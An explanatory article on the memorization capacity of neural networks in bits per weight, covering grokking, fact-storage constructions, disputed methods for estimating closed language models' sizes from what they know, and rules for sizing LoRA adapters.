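*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports the lowest figure, 0.785 bits per weight, for two-layer transformers trained on random labels. The measurement was meant to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. The grokking task was division modulo a prime number p, with the network trained on half of all possible problems and tested on the rest.

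For p = 113, there are 6,328 training problems, and memorizing an arbitrary answer to each takes about 43,300 bits, or about 55,000 weights at 0.785 bits per weight. The smallest networks that solved the task had slightly fewer weights than this, so they must have found a rule more compact than a list of answers.

One might expect grokking to begin as soon as a network is large enough to store the list. It did not. Many networks well above that size did well on new problems as soon as they fitted the training set. What mattered was how long memorizing took. When f is the share of a network's capacity that the data would fill, the number of passes needed to fit random labels was approximately

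12 · e^(11.1·f).

At f = 0.5 this is about 3,100 passes, and at f = 0.1 it is 37. Larger networks therefore memorize the same data much faster, while the time they take to find the rule changes less. Grokking began at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than finding the rule, though the predicted size was consistently somewhat off.

The fitted curves, extended to larger primes, predicted that no network of any size would reliably show grokking for p above about 168. In experiments with p = 197 and 199, no network size produced grokking in all ten runs. A network's capacity therefore limits what it can memorize but does not determine whether training ends in memorization.

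### Why the figures differ

| Study | Network | What it memorized | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | Recurrent networks | Random two-way labels | About 5 |
| Morris and colleagues, full precision | Small transformers | Random strings | 3.83 |
| Morris and colleagues, half precision | Small transformers | Random strings | 3.51 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | GPT-2-style models | Synthetic biographies | 2 |
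| Cheng | Time-series transformer | Random numbers | 1.7 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | GPT-2-style models | Synthetic biographies | 1 |
| Cheng | Convolutional network | Labels of random images | 1.0 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Two-layer transformers | Random labels | 0.785 |

The precision of the weights explains little of this spread. Doubling the number of bits used to store each weight increased capacity by only 9% in Morris and colleagues' models. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of trained models to 8 bits, the models lost no facts, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per weight.

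The number of exposures has a larger effect. Morris and colleagues trained every model on about two billion sequences, so a model saw each sequence nearly 60,000 times in a dataset of 35,700 but only about 256 times in a dataset of 8 million. That probably explains why models trained on the largest datasets appeared to store less. Allen-Zhu and Li used 1,000 exposures, which is between these two, but doubted that longer training would raise their figure.

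The studies also define success differently. If a model gives the correct token a probability of ½ and the vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, Morris and colleagues count 10 of the token's 11 bits as stored. Collins and colleagues count only whether the answer is right. A test that requires every answer to be right does not count a dataset the model has nearly learned.

Unlike a model that memorizes random strings, a model that memorizes biographies must also learn how English sentences express a birth date. This uses capacity that the count of facts leaves out. Consistent with this, capacity was slightly lower when Allen-Zhu and Li had another language model write the biographies, because that model added irrelevant details.

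Finally, the number of bits per weight depends on which weights are counted. GPT-2's embedding table holds one learned vector for each of the 50,256 tokens in its vocabulary, but the biographies used only 3,275 of those tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li left the unused rows out of W, so they count the smallest standard GPT-2 as having 88 million weights instead of 124 million. Including the unused rows would lower the result from 2 bits per weight to 1.4.

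### Does the required size grow in proportion to the facts?

The embedding table is also central to a dispute over how capacity grows with model size. Earlier studies of facts found that capacity grew linearly. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) found that a model needed 55 million weights to recall 80% of one million facts, and 160 million weights to recall 80% of seven million. These two points do not lie on a line through zero, since tripling the size multiplied the number of facts by seven. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) fitted a line to models with up to 38 million weights outside the embedding table, and the line also predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger. Extending the line, the study estimated that a model would need a trillion such weights to memorize the 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database, in 100 passes through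 the data.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity grows linearly with parameter count. They built facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France) by pairing each entity with each of three relations and drawing another entity at random as the answer. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn all N facts perfectly, where the width d is the length of each token's vector. For every N, they tried at least 120 combinations of training settings and allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data.

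The required width grew very slowly, from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. The best fit was

d = 2.76 · ln(N + 80.6) − 10.1,

and statistical tests rejected both a straight line and a power law. The power law was hard to rule out, because it still fitted the data up to 6,240 facts and failed only when Basareh and colleagues included larger datasets. The number of weights outside the embedding table grows with d², so by this formula it grows like (log N)², far more slowly than N.

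But each entity in these experiments has its own token, so the embedding table grows with the number of facts. The table below includes the embedding parameters.

| Facts | Width d | Weights outside the embedding table | Weights in the embedding table | Bits per weight outside the table | Bits per weight, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.33 | 183 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 1,560 | 10.33 | 1,436 | 5,404 | 9.8 | 2.06 |
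| 12,480 | 16.00 | 3,312 | 66,608 | 45.3 | 2.15 |
| 49,920 | 19.00 | 4,617 | 316,217 | 151.6 | 2.18 |

At the largest size, 99% of the weights are in the embedding table. The other 4,617 cannot hold the facts alone, since that would take 152 bits per weight and a full-precision weight has only 32. Counting all the weights, capacity levels off at 2.0 to 2.2 bits per weight, about what Allen-Zhu and Li found. Training with forty times as many exposures did not raise this capacity.

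Two further experiments by Basareh and colleagues are also consistent with about two bits per weight. In one, they kept the number of facts at 9,216 but replaced 9,216 entities and one relation with 96 entities and 96 relations. The smaller embedding table could no longer hold the facts, so the rest of the network had to grow, and the required width rose from 6 to 45. From the reported sizes, the total works out to 2.2 bits per weight in the first case and 1.8 in the second. In the other experiment, they kept the width at 8 and added layers. One layer could learn 730 facts and sixteen could learn 4,850, which they describe as growth slower than the number of layers. The totals are 2.0 and 1.9 bits per weight.

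OLMo-3, a newer transformer design, may be an exception. It learned 6,240 facts with a width of 6, while the GPT-2 design needed a width of 14. That would be about 5 bits per weight if OLMo-3 used one embedding table for both input and output, or 2.7 if it used two.

Basareh and colleagues attribute the earlier straight line to limited tuning and short training, and they have good evidence that both matter. When they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the required width grew like N^0.75 instead of log N. The earlier estimate for Wikidata may be too high for the same reason. If each fact holds 27 bits, enough to pick one of 134 million answers, the 15 billion facts hold 405 billion bits. Storing them at two bits per weight would take about 200 billion weights, a fifth of the original estimate.

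However, better tuning cannot remove the proportional growth. The bit-counting limit requires it when the number of bits per weight is fixed, and the square-root theorem for transformers avoids it only by using very many bits per weight. An ordinary language model has a fixed vocabulary, so its embedding table does not gain a row for each new person or place, and most of the growth must occur in the other weights.

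### How a network can store facts at this rate

The simplest memory for facts is a single d × d matrix. Represent each question, such as "the capital of France", by a vector k called a key, and each answer by a vector v called a value, all of length 1 and pointing in random directions. The matrix that stores N facts is the sum

M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_Nk_Nᵀ,

which is a form of Hebb's rule. Multiplying M by the key k₁ gives v₁ plus some interference from every other fact. The network's answer is the value with the largest dot product with the result, which is also how a language model picks its next token.

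The interference limits how many facts the matrix can store. In d dimensions, two random directions have a dot product of about 1/√d, so each of the other facts changes a wrong answer's score by about 1/√d · 1/√d = 1/d. Because the signs are random, N facts together change it by about √N/d. Without interference, the right answer leads by about 1. With d = 1,000, the matrix has a million weights, and by a rough estimate it can hold about 15,000 facts before some wrong answer outscores the right one. Each fact holds about 14 bits, so the matrix stores about 0.2 bits per weight.

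For a matrix acting on vectors of length d to store N facts, d² must in general be proportional to N·log N, as *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) confirmed by training such matrices. Storing more facts therefore requires longer vectors. A feed-forward layer can store more facts without longer vectors because its number of hidden units, h, can grow while d stays the same. The same study gave a construction in which the number of facts grows almost in proportion to hd, the number of connections between the layers.

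Garcia and colleagues simplified the construction and made its capacity grow at the best possible rate. Their layer multiplies the key by two random matrices to get two lists of h numbers, then multiplies the lists together entry by entry to get h features, φ(k). The output matrix is the same kind of sum as before, with φ(k) in place of k. Since the features of different keys are nearly perpendicular, the interference shrinks to about √(N·log N/(hd)), and the layer can store N facts without any training when hd is proportional to N·log N. The facts hold N·log₂N bits, so no layer with a fixed number of bits per weight can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The construction assumes real-valued weights, and rounding them to limited precision adds a logarithmic factor to the total number of bits.

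The constant factor is still large. Garcia and colleagues' best version calculates its matrices by least squares instead of drawing them at random. It needs 6 to 10 times as many weights as a layer trained by gradient descent to store the same number of facts. Earlier constructions need 10 to 104 times as many weights as this version.

Storing facts is harder for a layer inside a transformer, because the attention layer before it delivers only an approximate copy of the key. Garcia and colleagues inserted trained feed-forward layers into a small transformer and found that even when a layer stored every fact correctly, recall remained poor until the right answers won by a clear margin. Requiring a margin reduces capacity, as it does for Gardner's perceptron. But if the noise from the attention layer is limited, N·log N weights are still enough, up to a constant factor. Clustered keys or values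 also increase the number of weights needed, because similar facts interfere more. This matters for real language models, whose token vectors are far from evenly spread.

These constructions show that very different designs can store similar amounts per weight because storage is limited by the number of adjustable connections over which the interference can spread. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) reports experiments in which trained layers with and without gates needed almost the same number of weights to supply a transformer with its facts.

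All of this concerns facts stored in a single layer, but the layers of large models seem to store facts jointly. Allen-Zhu and Li report that removing the last layer of a model near its capacity can destroy much more than that layer's share of the facts, and they compare this joint storage to a combination lock.

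## Estimating a model's size from what it has stored

If a weight can store only a few bits, the number of facts stored in a model gives a lower bound on how many weights it has. Most companies keep the sizes of their leading language models secret, but anyone can test which facts the models have stored by asking them questions.

Suppose a database lists 5 billion facts, and a model correctly answers 200 of 1,000 questions drawn from it at random. The model has then stored about a fifth of the database, or a billion facts. If each answer takes 30 bits, enough to pick one of a billion possibilities, the model stores 30 billion bits. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for biographies, it needs at least 15 billion weights. At about 3.6 bits, near the average that Morris and colleagues found for random strings, it needs at least 8.3 billion. Better training might fit more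 bits into each weight, so only the number format sets a hard limit. With 16-bit weights, the model needs at least 1.9 billion of them.

The true size could be far larger, because the model also stores facts outside the database and uses weights for grammar, arithmetic and much else. Easy questions weaken the bound. For example, naming the country a lake lies in takes less than 8 bits, and a model may infer the answer from the lake's name.

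### A test built from obscure facts

In April 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, published Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP), a set of 1,400 questions for estimating model size. Li argued that facts such as a small museum's founding year follow no rule, so no improvement in training can compress them. The results below come from his later revision of the work unless otherwise noted.

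Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using six "landmark" models, ranging from one with 0.5 billion weights to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier holds those that none of them could answer. One question in the first tier asks for the capital of Norway, and one in the seventh asks where a small river in northern Russia ends. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong.

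A model's accuracy is its average share of correct answers over the seven tiers. Li measured it for 93 open-weight models, whose sizes are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, and fitted a line:

accuracy = 0.159 · log₁₀(W in billions) + 0.242.

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy, and the line accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Solving the line's equation for W gives a model's size from its accuracy. For example, an accuracy of 80.5% corresponds to 3.5 trillion weights.

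To test the line, Li left out one model at a time, refitted the line to the other 92 and predicted the size of the missing one. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. Some errors were much larger. Nvidia's Nemotron, which has 70 billion weights, was estimated at about 490 billion, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion. Li's 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction. Because the line relates accuracy to the logarithm of size, five extra points of accuracy double the estimated size.

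For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number active per token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), which suggests that facts are spread across all the experts. The contrast may be weaker than it looks, because the active counts mostly lie between 10 and 40 billion, and such a narrow range lowers R² by itself. Sturgeon and Chan (2026) point this out in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, an independent check of Li's first version. In that version, the median error in predicted size was only 13% larger with active weights than with total weights.

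Newer models did not store more facts than older models of the same size. By one estimate, the model size needed for a given score on reasoning benchmarks has halved every three to four months. If factual knowledge followed the same trend, accuracy would rise by 1.29 points per month at a fixed size. Li measured a rise of 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Sturgeon and Chan tried many variations of this test on the first version and found no gain in any of them. Better training has apparently reduced the number of weights needed for reasoning but has not increased the number of facts stored per weight.

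Li's estimates for closed models are 90% bands:

| Model | Accuracy | Estimated size, trillions of weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 1.5 to 15.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 1.1 to 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 0.9 to 9.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 0.7 to 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.07 to 0.75 |

Li calls these figures effective knowledge capacity, meaning the size of an open model that knows as much. The estimates at the top of the table are the least certain because the calibration set has only two reference points at a trillion weights or more. Li left out the Gemini 3 models because the sixth tier consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered correctly.

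### The dispute over the first version

Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion weights, and the figure spread quickly on social media. Sturgeon and Chan reran the analysis and found two problems. The scoring subtracted a point for every wrong answer, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This helped small models most, because they guess a lot when they don't know the answer. As a result, accuracy rose more slowly with size, and a high accuracy translated into a very large size estimate. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers, many because two researchers shared a name.

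Fixing both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a band from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan did not present this as the true size. They took the large drop as evidence that the estimates depend too much on the choice of method. Removing the floor also made the line fit the open models less well, with R² falling from 0.92 to 0.82.

Li replied that the criticisms were fair. He said he had produced the paper, code, data and website with AI agents in about four days, without any review. He listed estimates for GPT-5.5 under other scoring choices, ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and conceded that IKP "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revision drops the penalty for wrong answers, so the floor no longer matters, and removes 89 faulty questions.

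The choice of scoring still matters. In Li's comparison, restoring a one-point penalty with the floor lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1 from 2.2 to 1.2 trillion parameters and raises the one for Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.54 to 1.2 trillion. R² barely changes, from 0.91 to 0.93, so we can't tell from the open models which scoring is right for the closed ones. Li kept the version without a penalty because it leaves nothing to tune.

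### Refusals and failures of recall

The two estimates move in opposite directions because GPT-4.1 almost always guesses and the Claude models often decline to answer. Without a penalty, a refusal counts the same as not knowing the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 72.6%, which correspond to 49 billion and 1.1 trillion weights on Li's line. A 22-fold reduction between successive models is hard to believe, and refusal rates better explain the gap. On fifth-tier questions, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the time and its predecessor 15%.

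Li therefore treats the estimates for heavily safety-trained models as lower bounds. He also excluded open models that refused excessively from the calibration, so the line describes models that usually attempt an answer and is least suited to closed models that often refuse.

A model can also answer a question wrongly because it fails to recall a fact it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the text leading up to a fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test recall, they removed the text and asked four questions, two in each direction, such as where a band first played and which band first played there. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it answered each of the four questions correctly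 in most of its attempts.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34% when they had to answer immediately, and 11 to 12% even when they could reason first. In Google's Gemma 3 family, going from 1 to 27 billion weights reduced the share of facts not stored from 85% to 23%, but recall did not improve in the same way.

A test of a model's size depends on obscure facts, which are the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. Because it had stored nearly all the facts, Wikipedia facts of this kind can no longer distinguish the largest models by size.

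Poor recall causes a modest error in the counting argument. If the model in the opening example could recall only 70% of what it stored, the bound of 15 billion weights would be 30% below what its stored facts require. The error in Li's estimates can be much larger, because losing 10 points of accuracy makes a model look less than a quarter of its size. Reasoning before answering raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy by 17.3 points, which makes its estimated size 12 times as large even though its weights are the same. The average gain over 30 pairs of results was 2.3 points, so the effect varies widely between models.

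### Why the calibration is not a bit count

Li's estimates start from the idea that storage is limited, but they rely on the pattern among open models rather than on counting bits. Even if each of the 1,400 answers held 30 bits, a perfect score would show only that a model stores 42,000 bits. That takes 21,000 weights at 2 bits per weight, far fewer than the trillions Li estimates. Applying the pattern to closed models assumes that they learned from similar data in a similar way.

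Whether a model stores a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in the training data. Li compared 345 computer scientists in the questions and found that citation counts and a related index explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognized them. Models recognized researchers with distinctive names about twice as often as those with common East Asian names, after Li controlled for citations. They also gave the correct founding years of journals more often than the journals' prominence would suggest, and those of towns much less often. Articles and bibliographies often mention journals, while a town's founding date may appear in a single paragraph.

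A model trained on more scholarly text would therefore look larger on this test. Repeating facts more often has a similar effect, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with their biographies. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, could change which facts the small model sees. One reader of Sturgeon and Chan's post suggested testing the method on distilled open models.

A model may also store less than it could. A trillion-weight model trained only on an encyclopedia would know only what the encyclopedia contains, so the test would underestimate its size. The lack of improvement at a fixed size is consistent with open models being full, but it would also appear if they all learned from much the same web pages. Another reader expected companies to stop training on very obscure facts because they have little commercial value, which would push estimates based on such facts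 further below the true sizes.

### Famous books instead of obscure facts

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tried to limit the effect of differences in training data by using texts that nearly every model has seen, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland*. The method asks a model for the next word after fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 texts. It also records how much better the model does on these texts than on four obscure recent ones. Principal component analysis reduces the resulting 444 numbers per model to a single score, and an exponential curve converts the score into an estimated size.

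On 19 open models that use all their weights for every token, the curve had an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two. A perfect score would not require a large model here either. If the 37 texts averaged 200,000 words and each word took 10 bits, they would fit in 37 million weights, less than 0.5% of the smallest model tested. Larger models probably memorize the texts better because they have more capacity for any given text.

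Nikolić's estimate was below the true size for 15 of 16 mixture-of-experts models. For example, it was 198 billion for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion weights. The exception was WizardLM-2, estimated at 302 billion instead of 176 billion, which contradicts Nikolić's argument that the method can never overestimate such a model. To get a safe lower bound, Nikolić used either half the estimate or the size of the largest ordinary open model that the target clearly outperformed, whichever was larger. All 16 bounds were below the true size, ranging from 11% to 86% of it.

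For closed models, these bounds are much lower than Li's estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 has a bound of at least 433 billion weights, and GPT-4.1 at least 111 billion. Before halving, the estimate for GPT-4.1 was 122 billion, while Li's band starts at 677 billion. Both estimates could be right if GPT-4.1 is a mixture-of-experts model, since Nikolić's method underestimated MiMo-V2-Pro by a factor of five. The bounds are also limited by the largest ordinary open model in the comparison, which has 405 billion weights.

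### Choosing a size for a known dataset

Capacity can also help a designer decide how large a model to train, provided that storage limits the model. Companies often respond to factual errors by training a larger model or adding data, but Calderon told Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, that "if the facts are already encoded, neither helps".

Gerald Friedland and colleagues proposed sizing rules for small classifiers in *A Practical Approach to Sizing Neural Networks* (2018). They count one bit of capacity for each weight of a threshold unit, including the bias, and add up the bits across a layer. A later layer can add no more bits than the previous layer has units. In a network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output, the first layer counts for 50 · 101 = 5,050 bits and the output unit is limited to 50. The total is 5,100 bits, enough to store 5,100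 two-way labels. Earlier results show that such a network can shatter 5,001 points, which is close to this estimate.

One way to estimate how much capacity a dataset needs is to add up the coordinates of each point, sort the points by this total and count how often the label changes along the list. One threshold unit per change is enough if no two points with different labels have the same total. For exclusive-or, the totals are 0, 1, 1 and 2 and the labels are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so two units suffice. The count is an upper limit on the number of units needed, and for random labels it is far too high. With 10,000 randomly labeled points, the label changes about 5,000 times, while Baum's construction needs only 100 units in 100 dimensions.

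The rule for later layers is too strict. Under it, the second layer of a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units counts for only 1,000 bits, but Yun and colleagues' result implies that ReLU networks with two such layers can memorize about 250,000 labels. A layer of 1,000 threshold units passes on up to 1,000 bits for each data point, so its width does not limit the total stored over a whole dataset to 1,000 bits. A designer who followed the rule could build a much larger network than necessary.

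For language models, the usual sizing problem is choosing the rank of a low-rank adapter (LoRA) before training it. A LoRA is a small trainable addition to a frozen model that adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's large weight matrices. The rank r is the number of columns in one thin matrix and rows in the other. If the large matrix is 4,096 × 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights, while the adapter has 8,192·r.

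Engram's *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026) derives a formula for how many bits a single adapter can learn at each rank. It also measures the dataset in bits, as the frozen model's total loss on it before any further training. Text that the model already predicts well adds few bits to this total, and the smallest adapter with enough capacity for the total should fit the data. Engram sells customized models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

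The formula does not cover the interactions between the layers of a full transformer. Engram therefore measured capacity by training adapters on synthetic datasets, generated to contain an exact number of bits under the frozen model. In one run, a rank-6 adapter stored 6.67 of a dataset's 6.75 kilobytes. Engram reports that its predictions of the rank needed were also accurate on real datasets.

An adapter stores less per weight as its rank rises, so doubling the rank less than doubles the capacity. Redundancy accounts for some of this decline. Multiplying one thin matrix by an invertible r × r matrix and the other by its inverse leaves their product unchanged, which makes r² of the weights redundant. In the example above, that is 0.8% of the adapter's weights at rank 64 and 12.5% at rank 1,024, so redundancy alone would cause only a very small decline at low ranks.

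Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, found that adapters stored a couple of bits per trainable weight, well below what full models stored. This capacity per weight depended more on where in the model the adapter's weights were than on how many there were.

A simpler rule from Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, assumes 2 bits per weight and one bit of new information per token. Under these assumptions, an adapter reaches capacity when the training data contain twice as many tokens as the adapter has weights. In Baseten's experiments with up to 30,000 examples, only adapters of ranks 1 and 4 did clearly worse than the others.

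Suppose a company has 25,000 training documents of 400 tokens each, or 10 million tokens, and adapts two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of a model's 32 layers. Each unit of rank adds 524,288 weights. Baseten's rule gives 5 million weights, or rank 10. But if the frozen model predicts the documents with an average loss of 0.3 bits per token, the added weights need to store only 3 million bits, and rank 3 is enough at 2 bits per weight. For a much larger dataset, the same calculation would give too low a rank, because each added unit of rank stores less than the one before.
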